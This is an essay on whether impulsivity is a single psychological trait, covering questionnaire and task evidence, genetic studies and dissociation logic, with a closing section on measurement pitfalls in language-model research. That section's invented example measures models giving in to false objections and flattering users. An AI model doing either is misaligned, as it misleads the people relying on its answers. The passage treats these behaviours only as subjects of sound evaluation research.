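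The word also matters in psychiatric diagnosis. At least 18 disorders in the fourth edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual had criteria related to impulsivity, according to Purdue University's *Personality Pathways to Rash Action*. If the four behaviors have different causes, two patients who are both recorded as impulsive may have little in common.

### From one trait to five

An influential attempt to divide impulsivity started with questionnaires. Whiteside and Lynam (2001), in *The Five Factor Model and impulsivity*, gave more than 400 young adults a general personality inventory and a number of common impulsivity scales. Their factor analysis of 21 measures produced four factors:

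- Urgency is the tendency to act rashly when upset.
- Lack of premeditation is acting without considering the consequences.
- Lack of perseverance is giving up when bored, tired or frustrated.
- Sensation seeking is an interest in exciting and new activities.

The model's name, UPPS, comes from the initials. Lynam and others later added positive urgency, the tendency to act rashly when in a very good mood, and the original urgency became negative urgency.

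The model changes what "impulsivity" refers to. According to NITRC's *UPPS-P Impulsive Behavior Scale*, the questionnaire measures distinct traits that lead to impulsive-type behavior, rather than trait impulsivity. In this view, impulsive behavior can have several causes, which need not correlate. For example, one student might drop a course out of boredom and another after a bad day.

Some of the five traits may not be distinct, though. *Impulsive dispositions and alcohol* cites correlations of .46 to .69 between positive and negative urgency, and retest reliabilities of .81 to .93 for the five scales. Correcting for those reliabilities raises the .69 to between .74 and .85. Gregory Smith and Melissa Cyders, who helped develop the idea of positive urgency, have suggested combining the two scales when they don't predict different things. Whether they do is a better test than the size of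 the correlation, because two closely related traits can still be worth separating if only one leads to, say, heavy drinking.

### Questionnaires against tasks

Cyders and Ayca Coskunpinar then asked whether the questionnaires agree with laboratory tasks. In their meta-analysis of 27 studies, the overall correlation between the two was only .097, as Coskunpinar, Dir and Cyders report in *Measurement of Constructs Using Self-Report and Behavioral Lab Tasks*.

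Lumping different traits together does not explain such a low figure. If it did, the correlations would have risen when researchers paired each UPPS trait with a particular kind of task, but they barely did. The highest was .134, between lack of planning and a preference for immediate rewards. Negative urgency and failures to hold back a response correlated at .106. Coskunpinar and colleagues suggest that questionnaires and tasks may measure different constructs, and warn that a shared name encourages people to think of them as one.

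Sharma, Markon and Clark (2014), in *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors*, separately factor-analyzed the published correlations among questionnaires and among tasks. The tasks formed four factors: inattention, inhibition, impulsive decision-making and shifting. The questionnaires formed three, each matching a broad personality trait that psychologists had already named, such as neuroticism or extraversion. Psychologists who dropped the term "impulsivity" might therefore need few new terms to replace it.

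The questionnaire factors correlated weakly or very weakly with the task factors. But both kinds of measure were moderately related to problems in daily life, such as substance use, gambling and delinquency, and together they predicted these problems better than either did alone. This improvement in prediction is stronger evidence for a split than the weak correlation, because the tasks could not have improved the predictions if they measured only noise.

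Scores on different tasks also correlate only weakly with one another. Caswell, Bond and colleagues (2015), in *Further evidence of the heterogeneous nature of impulsivity*, gave 160 students ten tasks and the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a widely used questionnaire. They found four unrelated factors and concluded that impulsivity is a set of independent subtypes. The stop-signal task and a memory task that tempts people to respond too early, both supposed measures of inhibition, loaded on separate factors. The go/no-go task and the questionnaire didn't load on any of the four factors.

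This study is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. The delay-discounting factor consisted of two questionnaires with the same format, while two tasks in which people actually waited for points did not load on it. Another factor, for deciding on too little information, included two versions of the same game. Nearly identical tests will form a factor whether or not they reflect a distinct kind of impulsivity. The correlations were also so low overall that the data barely met the usual standard for factor analysis, scoring .511 on an index that should exceed .5.

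### The case for rejecting impulsivity

In *Rejecting impulsivity as a psychological construct*, Strickland and Johnson (2020) argue that psychologists should drop the concept altogether. Their psychometric argument is that supposedly impulsive traits and behaviors are largely uncorrelated and do not load on a single general factor. A common cause should affect all of its measures to some degree, and researchers have looked for such a cause with many questionnaires and tasks.

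They also argue that neuroscientists have found no central mechanism behind impulsive behavior, only separate brain regions and chemical systems for different types. Caswell and colleagues mention that two forms of inhibition, stopping a movement that has begun and holding back one that has not, may depend on different neurotransmitters.

The clinical argument is that the types relate differently to health and respond differently to drugs and therapy. If a drug helped people hold back responses but didn't make them more patient, a trial with a stop-signal task would show that it reduces impulsivity, while a trial with a delay-discounting task would show that it does not. The results would seem to conflict only because both trials used the word "impulsivity" for what they measured.

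Finally, the everyday meaning of "impulsivity" can confuse people outside research. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychologists* (2020) adds that the diagnostic manual defines impulsive behavior differently for attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder than for antisocial personality disorder.

Weak correlations and different chemical systems in the brain together make a stronger case for splitting impulsivity than either does alone. Unreliable tests could explain the weak correlations, but not why the behaviors depend on different chemical systems. Different systems would not rule out a general tendency toward impulsivity if people who scored high on one measure also tended to score high on the others.

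Johnson compares impulsivity to being bad at basketball. A player may be too short, unable to dribble or unwilling to pass, but "It doesn’t mean that height is the same thing as selfishness." The comparison is a good argument against treating impulsivity as a common cause, since being bad at basketball doesn't make anyone short, but a weaker one against every use of a total score. A coach can still rank players by overall ability, and a clinic might have reason to add up the ways in which patients act rashly. The clinic would have to justify the weight it gave each part, though, and could not cite the total as the reason for a patient's behavior.

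Some researchers who study delay discounting agree that impulsivity is not a single construct. In *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field, but Bailey et al. overstate the problems*, they respond to the criticism that delay discounting hardly correlates with measures of impulsivity. They say this is not surprising, because impulsivity has many forms with little correlation among them. The reply is consistent, since failing to correlate with a general impulsivity can't count against a measure if no such thing exists. But delay discounting then needs other evidence of what it measures.

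The debate has only partly changed research practice. According to *Impulsivity during adolescent development*, a review of a large American study of young people, researchers still routinely use measures of inhibitory control and reward sensitivity as indicators of impulsivity.

### A general factor from 48 measures

The most direct reply to Strickland and Johnson is *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable, and predictive psychological trait*, by Huang, Luan and colleagues (2024). They argue that earlier studies treated impulsivity as either one trait or several, and rarely considered that a general factor and specific factors might exist together.

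They recruited 1,676 people in China, aged 17 to 65, who completed ten questionnaires and ten tasks online within two weeks. These produced 28 questionnaire scores and 20 task scores. The tasks included stop-signal, go/no-go and delay-discounting tasks, a game in which each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst the balloon, and a task in which participants judged how much time had passed. Three months later, 196 of the participants repeated all the questionnaires and tasks.

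The correlations were much as Strickland and Johnson would have expected. Most questionnaire scores correlated well with one another. Scores from different tasks correlated only weakly, and many correlations between tasks and questionnaires were close to zero.

Huang and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model with a general factor, which they call I, and six specific factors. Three of the specific factors each came from a single task (time estimation, delay discounting and an information-gathering game), and the other three came from questionnaires on sensation seeking, sensitivity to punishment and sensitivity to reward. The model explained 53 percent of the total variance, and the general factor explained 20 percent. The general factor had a retest reliability of .85, higher than that of any other factor or any single measure.

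They consider 20 percent "not high but also not particularly low". For comparison, they cite general factors that explained 18 percent of the variance in risk preference, 35 percent in intelligence and 41 percent in psychopathology. They conclude that impulsivity is a real trait and that it is too early to reject it.

The bifactor model also fit better than the alternatives, but this is weak support, because bifactor models usually do. Its CFI was .930, compared with .908 for a model with six correlated factors. The loadings, which appear in the supplement to Huang and colleagues' paper, say more about what the general factor is:

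| Measure | Loading on I | Variance that I explains |
|---|---|---|
| Negative urgency | .74 | 55% |
| Lack of premeditation | .68 | 46% |
| Positive urgency | .63 | 40% |
| Lack of perseverance | .54 | 29% |
| Sensation seeking (UPPS) | .22 | 5% |
| Go/no-go errors | .11 | 1% |
| Delay discounting (three amounts) | .05 to .06 | Less than 1% |
| Stop-signal time | .05 | Less than 1% |
| Balloon game | −.04 | Less than 1% |

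No task had a loading on the factor I larger than .13, positive or negative. On average, I explains about 33 percent of the variance in a questionnaire score and half a percent in a task score. About 99 percent of the variance the factor explains is in the questionnaires.

The figure of 20 percent therefore depends mainly on how many tasks the study included. When Huang and colleagues analyzed the questionnaires alone, the general factor explained 34 percent of the variance. Adding 20 tasks unrelated to that factor would lower the figure to 28/48 × 34, or 20 percent, which is what they found. With 40 such tasks, it would have been 14 percent. None of these percentages measures how unitary impulsivity is, and comparing them with figures for intelligence is informative only if the sets of tests were chosen in the same way.

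The loadings do challenge part of the UPPS model. The general factor alone implies a correlation of .50 between negative urgency and lack of premeditation, but only .16 between negative urgency and sensation seeking. At least in self-reports, four of the five UPPS traits have a good deal in common, while sensation seeking looks like a different trait that psychologists also labeled impulsivity. Huang and colleagues point out that the first scale for sensation seeking had no connection with impulsivity. Duckworth and Kern could also distinguish questionnaires on sensation seeking from those on controlling impulses, though they judged self-control as a whole to be "coherent but multidimensional".

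### Could noise hide a link with the tasks?

The tasks had an average retest reliability of .44, compared with .66 for the questionnaires. Spearman's formula implies that a task and a questionnaire with these reliabilities would show a correlation of √(.44 × .66), or about .54, even if their true correlation were perfect. Most of the observed correlations were far below that. Correcting the meta-analytic correlation of .097 for these reliabilities raises it only to about .18.

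The same check works for the loadings. If a task with a reliability of .44 measured only I, it would load at √.44, or about .66, which is five times the largest loading in the study. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because in a sample of 1,676 people a correlation near zero should fall within about .05 of its true value.

Delay discounting is an especially clear case because it can be measured reliably. *Impulsive dispositions and alcohol* cites retest reliabilities of .76 to .89 over an average of nine days for impulsive choice, which includes delay discounting. Yet delay discounting was almost unrelated to the general factor in Huang and colleagues' data.

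A narrow range of participants might matter more. Leontyev and Yamauchi (2025), in *Core components of emotional impulsivity*, note that researchers have found few correlations between emotional impulsivity questionnaires and behavioral measures outside clinical groups. Patients may differ from one another, or from healthy people, more than volunteers do, so studies of patients could find a correlation that other studies miss. But a narrow range should also have weakened the correlations among the questionnaires, which remained strong. It could explain why only the correlations with tasks are weak if the volunteers were much more alike in what the tasks measure than in how they describe themselves, but not otherwise.

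So Strickland and Johnson are right that no single trait accounts for the scores on both kinds of measure. But as with self-control, impulsivity could still be a single trait if the tasks don't measure it.

### Is the general factor more than a way of answering?

Because the general factor rests almost entirely on questionnaires, it may partly reflect how people fill them in. A habit of agreeing with statements or choosing extreme answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should affect all the questionnaires. A scale for pursuing goals loaded −.03 on the general factor, and a scale for enjoying rewards loaded .12.

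A willingness to admit faults is harder to rule out. Few people are embarrassed to say they like excitement, but "I often get into trouble because I don't think before I act" is unflattering. People who judge themselves harshly might agree with many such statements, which would produce high loadings for rashness and low ones for sensation seeking. The questionnaires also have similar items. "I say things without thinking" and "When I am upset, I often act without thinking" come from different scales, and such near-duplicates will correlate even if they cover only a small part of what psychologists mean by impulsivity.

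Evidence from other people's reports makes a pure method effect less likely. In Duckworth and Kern's meta-analysis of self-control, questionnaires in which others described the person had the strongest correlations, both with each other and with other types of measures. If self-reports reflected only people's willingness to criticize themselves, other people's descriptions should not agree with them. Huang and colleagues collected no such descriptions, so their study cannot show how much of I would remain without the method effect.

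Huang and colleagues did test whether I predicts behavior. Participants reported their drinking, smoking, impulsive buying, impulsive eating, internet gaming, and use of short-video apps and social media over the previous three months. For each behavior, the researchers trained algorithms to identify roughly the top 10 percent of participants, first from age, sex, education and occupation, and then with I added. They measured success with d′, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an accuracy of about 70 percent. They called I a good predictor if it raised d′ by at least .10, which is a low bar because it adds only about two percentage points of accuracy.

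The I factor met that threshold for buying, eating, short videos and social media, but not for drinking, smoking or gaming. Adding the task scores helped only slightly, and only for social media. No task correlated above .10 in size with any of the seven behaviors. This conflicts with Sharma and colleagues' finding that tasks help predict problems in daily life, although Huang and colleagues note that correlations in that meta-analysis varied widely. They ranged from zero, between a laboratory gambling task and problem gambling, to .66, between a questionnaire and delinquency.

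The successful predictions are less impressive than they sound because, as in the Stanford data, the predictors and outcomes were both self-reports, and some had nearly the same content. Impulsive buying, for instance, was measured with a "buying impulsiveness scale", and the impulsivity scales from which Huang and colleagues extracted I include the items "I buy things on impulse" and "I sometimes eat myself sick". The measures of short-video and social media use were adapted from addiction questionnaires, on which people who see themselves as lacking control are likely to score high.

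Huang and colleagues suggest that the factor I added little to the prediction of drinking, smoking and gaming because age, sex, education and occupation already predicted them well. That may be part of the reason, but the correlations were also weak after controlling for those variables. No impulsivity questionnaire correlated above .19 with drinking or above .10 with smoking. The smoking scores were heavily skewed, which would lower the correlations somewhat. Even so, I predicted answers to questions about buying on impulse better than answers to questions about alcohol and cigarettes, which is what we would expect if shared wording and method contributed to the results.

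The predictions also held up fairly well when Huang and colleagues applied them to behavior reported three months later. This rules out a passing mood as the main explanation, but not a stable habit of self-criticism, which would last that long. The test was small, with only 16 people in the top group for buying and nine for smoking. Phone logs and bank records would be more convincing than a second questionnaire.

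### What should replace the word?

Huang and colleagues' data support a stable dimension on which people describe themselves as more or less rash and careless. They built the Adjustable Impulsivity Scale to measure it. The full 50-item scale correlates at .93 with I, and the first ten items alone correlate at .86. The scale is useful for measuring how people see their own self-control, but it can't replace a stop-signal or delay-discounting task, and a high score doesn't establish that one underlying cause makes a person rash.

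Strickland and Johnson recommend replacing impulsivity with several better-defined factors, such as response inhibition and delay discounting. But weak correlations are a problem for some of these replacements too. Response inhibition tasks correlate poorly with one another, as research on executive function also found. *Impulsive dispositions and alcohol* cites a study in which a delay discounting questionnaire and a task with real delays correlated at only .14. In another study, that task correlated more strongly with negative urgency. If weak correlations justify rejecting impulsivity, they also justify rejecting response inhibition.

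For response inhibition, then, it is often safest to use the name of the task. A researcher who has used only a stop-signal task can report how long people took to stop, without claiming that those who stop slowly also have trouble holding back in other situations. Delay discounting is easier to justify as a separate construct when researchers measure it by asking about sums of money. The same person discounts 50, 500 and 5,000 yuan in much the same way, and the scores are stable over time. But all three scores come from one task, so they don't show that someone who is impatient about money would also be impatient about food or waiting in line.

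## What evidence besides correlations can justify a split?

Two attributes can deserve separate names even though they correlate. Tall adults tend to weigh more than short ones, but height determines which shelf a person can reach, while weight determines how much the person adds to an elevator's load. Genes and childhood nutrition affect both, but an adult who eats less will lose weight and stay the same height. A weak correlation alone doesn't justify a split, because two noisy tests of a single ability will hardly correlate.

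We separate height from weight because they have different consequences, partly different causes and different responses to a diet. Researchers can look for the same kinds of evidence when they consider splitting a psychological construct.

### Different outcomes

Negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset, predicts many problems that other kinds of impulsivity barely predict. *Impulsive Reactivity to Emotion and Vulnerability to Psychopathology* (Carver and Johnson, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 115 studies with more than 40,000 participants. Negative urgency correlated at .34 with a group of problems that included substance use, aggression and disordered eating, while the other traits in the UPPS model of impulsivity correlated at .08 to .14. For depressive symptoms, the correlations were .45 for negative urgency and −.04 to .11 for the other traits.

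A total score would hide this difference. The four original UPPS scales correlated with one another at only .22 on average. If the other three scales correlate with depression at .04 on average, the total of all four correlates with it at

(.45 + 3 × .04) / √(4 + 12 × .22) = .22

which is half the correlation for urgency alone. Carver and Johnson describe a study from 2017 in which something similar happened. Daniel Gustavson and others had combined the urgency scales with scales for lack of premeditation and self-control. The combined index was related to externalizing problems, such as substance use and aggression, but not to internalizing problems, such as depression and anxiety. When the researchers used only the urgency scales, both relationships appeared.

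Smith, McCarthy and Zapolski (2009) argue in *On the value of homogeneous constructs for construct validation, theory testing* that psychologists should test theories on homogeneous constructs, meaning those with a single dimension. Grouping such constructs can be useful for description, but in their view the resulting composite does not refer to any definable psychological process. They therefore doubt the usual approach to psychiatric diagnosis, which groups different symptoms into syndromes.

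Deciding when a construct is homogeneous enough is harder. *On the validity and utility of discriminating among impulsivity-like traits* found that lack of planning and lack of persistence were distinct facets of one broader trait, while urgency and sensation seeking were only very modestly related to that trait or to each other. A researcher could count three traits, or four by separating planning from persistence. The better choice depends on whether planning and persistence predict different things.

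Adding a second measure can improve a prediction even when both measures assess the same attribute. Suppose two tests of an attribute each have a reliability of .50, and the attribute correlates at .60 with an outcome. One test explains 18 percent of the variance in the outcome, and the two together explain 24 percent, because their errors partly cancel out. An improvement in prediction therefore supports a split only if this reduction in error can't explain it.

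A reversal, in which one test correlates more strongly with drinking and the other with depression, is more convincing evidence for a split. Noise lowers all of a test's correlations by the same factor. If one test correlates at .40 with drinking and .20 with depression, a noisier test of the same attribute might correlate at .20 and .10, but it should not correlate at .10 and .20.

Negative urgency was the best predictor of both kinds of problem, so its results are not a reversal. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because the UPPS scales are all reliable. But the urgency questions are about being upset, which gives them an advantage in predicting depression. Negative urgency also loads .58 on neuroticism, the general tendency to feel negative emotions, so the two share about a third of their variance. Carver and Johnson cite several studies in which urgency still predicted psychological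 problems after controlling for neuroticism or similar traits. *Impulsigenic personality* raises another possibility, that urgency is a jangle error, a new name for what happens when people who plan poorly also have strong moods.

The same kind of evidence can count against a split. Positive and negative urgency correlated at .37 to .59 in the studies that Carver and Johnson cite, low enough that they could be separate traits. But their average correlations with psychological problems were similar (.30 and .34), and they had comparable effects on when young adolescents started drinking. Both were also related to depression, even though depression might seem to involve only negative emotions. Carver and Johnson therefore prefer a single urgency construct with two facets.

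### Different causes

Genetic studies offer a way to compare the causes of two traits. A genome-wide association study looks through the DNA of many people for variants that are more common in those who score high on a trait. Researchers can then estimate a genetic correlation, which measures how far the same variants affect two traits in the same way. If g₁ and g₂ are the genetic parts of the two scores, it is

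r_g = cov(g₁, g₂) / √(var(g₁) × var(g₂))

Random measurement error isn't inherited, so it makes estimates of the genetic correlation between two traits less precise but doesn't lower them on average. The two traits can be measured in different people.

In *Executive Function and Impulsivity Predict Distinct Genetic Variance in Internalizing Problems*, Gustavson, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare task performance with self-reports. Their executive function factor came from five tasks that 427,037 people did for the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their impulsivity factor came from UPPS and Barratt questionnaires that more than 120,000 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe filled in. They left out sensation seeking because it was unrelated to several of the other scales.

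The genetic correlation between low executive function and impulsivity was .13, with a 95% confidence interval from .07 to .20. Gustavson and colleagues also separated out what positive and negative urgency shared beyond general impulsivity. This urgency factor had a genetic correlation of .00 with low executive function.

They then used both traits to predict the genetic part of other characteristics. Each figure below controls for the other trait and for the urgency factor:

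| Characteristic | Low executive function | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Internalizing problems | .15 | .36 |
| Externalizing problems | .13 | .55 |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | .38 | Not significant |
| Compulsive disorders | .22 | −.17 |
| Body mass index | Not significant | .26 |
| Educational attainment | −.33 | −.30 |

The result for compulsive disorders (obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia) is the most useful for deciding on a split, because low executive function and impulsivity have genetic correlations with these disorders in opposite directions, and noise can't reverse the sign of a correlation. A "poor self-control" score that added the two together would have a genetic correlation of only about .04 with the disorders. But this is also one of the least certain results, since the data on obsessive-compulsive disorder came from fewer than 10,000 people and the interval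 for impulsivity ran from −.31 to −.04.

The study is good evidence that the tasks and the questionnaires measure different things. It is weaker evidence that there are two kinds of self-control, because executive function was measured only with tasks and impulsivity only with questionnaires. If willingness to admit faults is partly inherited, it will contribute to the genetic part of the questionnaire scores. The executive function factor also had a coefficient of .76 with general cognitive ability, so the study may largely have separated impulsivity from intelligence. However, Gustavson and colleagues cite earlier work in which executive function was linked to mental disorders independently of general cognitive ability.

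An earlier twin study by Naomi Friedman and others found genetic correlations from −.44 to −.04 between good executive function and the five UPPS traits, so the overlap could be larger than the genome-wide estimate. The genome-wide estimate is far more precise, but it applies only to people of European ancestry, and many of the samples were older and better off than the general population.

Causes are informative about whether to split a construct when they act selectively, so that a cause raises one attribute without affecting the other. Clear differences in cause don't always call for a split, since a broken leg is the same injury whether it came from a fall or a car crash. Distinct conditions can also share a cause, as lung cancer and heart disease share smoking.

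### Different responses to intervention

The most direct way to find out whether something acts selectively is to intervene. If a drug, an injury or training changes one ability and leaves another unchanged, psychologists call the result a dissociation. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, discusses the case of H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to stop his seizures. Afterward he could not retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Many neuroscientists concluded that memory for facts and events is distinct from memory for skills.

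A single dissociation like this can also arise within one system if one task is harder than the other. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) cites experiments that Karl Lashley reported in 1930. Rats did much worse in a complex maze after losing more than 15 percent of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but losing as much as 50 percent did not affect their performance in a simpler maze. This difference does not show that rats have separate abilities for complex and simple mazes.

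Suppose that two tasks draw on the same mental capacity, which is 100 units in a healthy person. The hard task needs 80 units and the easy task needs 40, and performance falls in proportion to any shortage. If an injury reduces the capacity to 50 units, performance on the easy task remains perfect, while performance on the hard task drops to 50/80, or about 63 percent. Only the hard task suffers because it needs more of the shared capacity, but the result could be mistaken for the loss of a special ability.

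In this example, no amount of damage can impair the easy task and spare the hard one. That is why the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked in 1955 for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails the first task but not the second, and another with damage elsewhere shows the reverse. Two drugs would provide the same kind of evidence if one improved only response inhibition and the other improved only patience.

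A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks depend on separate systems, although Teuber wrote that one was needed for "conclusive proof". In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who has the opposite problem. Both foods go through the same digestive system, and only some small chemical processes differ. He also notes that people may have a backup for one task but not for another. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write properly, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

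*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reaches a similar conclusion by systematically damaging a simple electrical system whose parts were known in advance. Double dissociations typically did not reveal those parts. Davies replies to this kind of criticism that neuropsychologists don't need proof because, like other scientists, they look for the best explanation of all the evidence. A double dissociation can favor one explanation without ruling out the others.

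Both are right, but the allergy example also shows that the answer depends on what researchers want to split. The two patients are a very good reason to distinguish a prawn allergy from a peanut allergy, since each has to avoid a different food, but they are no reason to divide digestion into two systems.

Interventions can also provide evidence of a link between traits that hardly correlate. In a study by Andrew Peckham and Sheri Johnson, people who trained on a go/no-go task for six sessions reported less emotional impulsivity afterward than people on a waiting list. This suggests that holding back responses is linked to acting rashly on emotions, even though the two correlate weakly in most samples. But people on a waiting list have no reason to expect improvement, and those who trained may have reported what they hoped for. Giving the comparison group an equally demanding but irrelevant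 task would address this problem, both here and in studies that look for dissociations.

### Does the mechanism settle where to split?

Craver shows that researchers can settle only some of these disputes by splitting a construct when two mechanisms produce it and merging two constructs when they share one. For example, the two kidneys are separate mechanisms, and either can fail without the other, but there is only one kind of blood filtering. He argues that researchers should split a process only if its parts also differ in what triggers them, what they do or how they developed. Memory for facts and memory for skills meet this condition, because people acquire facts by being told them and skills by practice, and use them for different purposes.

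Craver contrasts memory with the self in discussing an argument by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. A circle looks larger when small circles surround it, but people who reach for a disk in its place open their fingers by the right amount. Conscious vision and the control of reaching therefore seem to depend on separate mechanisms, and Ramachandran takes this as a sign that the unified self is an illusion. Craver objects that a self is an entity, like a mouse, and not an activity, like remembering, and that nobody divides a mouse into several animals because it contains many mechanisms.

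By this reasoning, separate mechanisms would matter to the case for splitting impulsivity if the word refers to one process, such as a failure to hold back. They would matter less if the word describes a person's overall character, which many processes can shape, or a composite whose parts need not correlate.

Many philosophers think that a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. But Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that people decide partly by convention which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

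For example, stopping a hand movement and stopping an eye movement involve different muscles and partly different nerves. A researcher can accurately describe them as one mechanism, which cancels a planned movement, or as two mechanisms that use different nerves. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) examines two later attempts to improve this account of natural kinds and argues that they have drawbacks of their own.

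Some splits are better than others, and experiments can show which distinctions matter for a particular purpose, such as choosing a treatment.

### The cost of splitting too readily

If almost any mechanism can be divided further, researchers need a reason to stop. One reason is that psychology already has more constructs than it can use. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases covering 30 years. They found that researchers publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and use most measures very few times. Fragmentation has increased, with no trend toward shared standards. They conclude that fragmentation causes redundancy and confusion and holds back cumulative progress.

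An unnecessary split also lowers reliability and increases false positives in individual studies. If a 50-item questionnaire measures one attribute with a reliability of .90, dividing it into five ten-item scales gives each scale a reliability of about .64. Relating the five scales, rather than the total, to ten outcomes raises the number of comparisons from 10 to 50. If there are no real relationships, the expected number of false positives at the usual 5 percent threshold rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

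But researchers can also settle on a set of constructs too early. Carver and Johnson warn that being too committed to one view of a construct can discourage people from exploring others. For instance, those who define impulsivity as rash action have little reason to look for it in depressed people, who are often passive. Carver and Johnson define it as a reflexive reaction, so giving up as soon as one feels sad can also be impulsive.

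They are also concerned that the Research Domain Criteria, a framework the US National Institute of Mental Health uses to set funding priorities, includes response inhibition but has no obvious place for impulsive reactions to emotion. Gustavson and colleagues note that the framework puts impulsivity and executive function in the same category, cognitive control, although their genetic results differ.

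Researchers can heed both warnings by publishing separate scores for the parts of a construct without giving each part a new name. Other teams could then check whether the parts differ in their outcomes, causes or responses to treatment, and whether the differences replicate. Carver and Johnson leave their own construct open to this kind of revision. They suggest that the real source of vulnerability may be a general reliance on habit, with emotion as only one of its triggers.

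## What changes when the subjects are language models?

Psychologists who split a construct usually correlate scores across people. Researchers who study language models must choose whether to correlate scores across models, across prompts given to one model, or across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. This choice of unit of analysis can reverse the result.

### Models, prompts and checkpoints

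Suppose that researchers measure how often a model gives in to a false objection and how often it flatters the user. The figures in this table are invented:

| Unit of analysis | Gives in | Flatters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models X, Y and Z | 20%, 40%, 60% | 30%, 60%, 60% | .87 |
| Medical, historical and mathematical prompts given to Y | 20%, 40%, 60% | 80%, 50%, 50% | −.87 |
| Early, middle and final checkpoints of Y | 60%, 50%, 40% | 60%, 75%, 60% | 0 |

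All three rows can be true at once, since Y gives in 40 percent of the time and flatters 60 percent on average, and its final checkpoint has the same scores. The first row would help someone choosing a model, because the model that gives in least also flatters least. But it doesn't show that the two behaviors have a common source inside any model. Some developers might train their models harder to please users, which could encourage both behaviors in separate ways.

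The second row is about what triggers each behavior in Y, and the third is about whether training changes the two behaviors together. Correlations across checkpoints need particular care because any two behaviors that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Researchers can also miscount their observations by treating dependent ones as independent, an error called pseudoreplication that Lin (2026) warns against in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. If 12 models each give 1,000 answers, the 12,000 answers provide only 12 observations for a correlation across models. The extra answers make each model's score more precise but don't add models. Lin recommends averaging the answers within each model when the claim is about models, or using statistical methods that account for the clustering.

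### Few models, many of them related

With 12 models, an observed correlation of .15 has a 95% interval from about −.46 to .67, so the two behaviors could be anything from moderately negatively correlated to strongly positively correlated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

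A small sample of models has already produced a misleading correlation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Among the first seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks were worse at recognizing harmless behavior in records of other agents. The rank correlation was −.64, which looked like a trade-off between safety and avoiding undue suspicion. With 18 models, it was .02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from these 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least .50 in either direction.

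Leaving out one developer at a time gave results between −.22 and .39 for the 18 models. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may not be independent observations. In the extreme case, 12 models could be four sets of three identical copies, which would leave the study with only four observations. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .15 would then run from about −.95 to .97.

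Related models are not identical, and studies disagree about how much more alike they are than unrelated models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 vision-language models answered correctly, and found an average correlation of .67 within families and .53 between families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related pairs and other pairs among 15 models, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing models from different families barely reduced the errors they shared.

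For a correlation across models, the extra similarity within a family matters more than the similarity among all models. A weakness that all models share lowers every score but leaves the correlation unchanged, while a weakness shared only within a family makes that family's models partly redundant as data points. Nobody knows in advance how large this extra similarity is for a given behavior, so the safest approach is to treat the family as the unit when estimating uncertainty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this by resampling whole families of models.

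A very large sample doesn't remove the problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. An earlier team started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. Kearns also doubts that models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the models in use change quickly. Selective release could also narrow the range of scores and weaken correlations, as happens when psychologists test only university students.

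### General capability as a confound

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. This general capability can make otherwise unrelated behaviors correlate. If two measures each correlate at .70 with capability and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at .70 × .70, or .49.

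Capability can also hide a correlation. Let r be the correlation between two measures, and let a and b be their correlations with capability. The correlation that remains among equally capable models is

r_partial = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose that more capable models are better at resisting false claims (r = .60) but worse at resisting the urge to flatter (r = −.50). If the two kinds of resistance are uncorrelated in the raw data, their partial correlation controlling for capability is .30 / √(.64 × .75), or .43. A researcher who ignored capability would miss this relationship and treat the two as separate behaviors.

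Kearns examined how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from model size, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Across 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects, the average rank correlation between tasks was .64. After Kearns controlled for size, it fell to .48, and some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Most of the agreement therefore remained, and it may still reflect general capability, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them.

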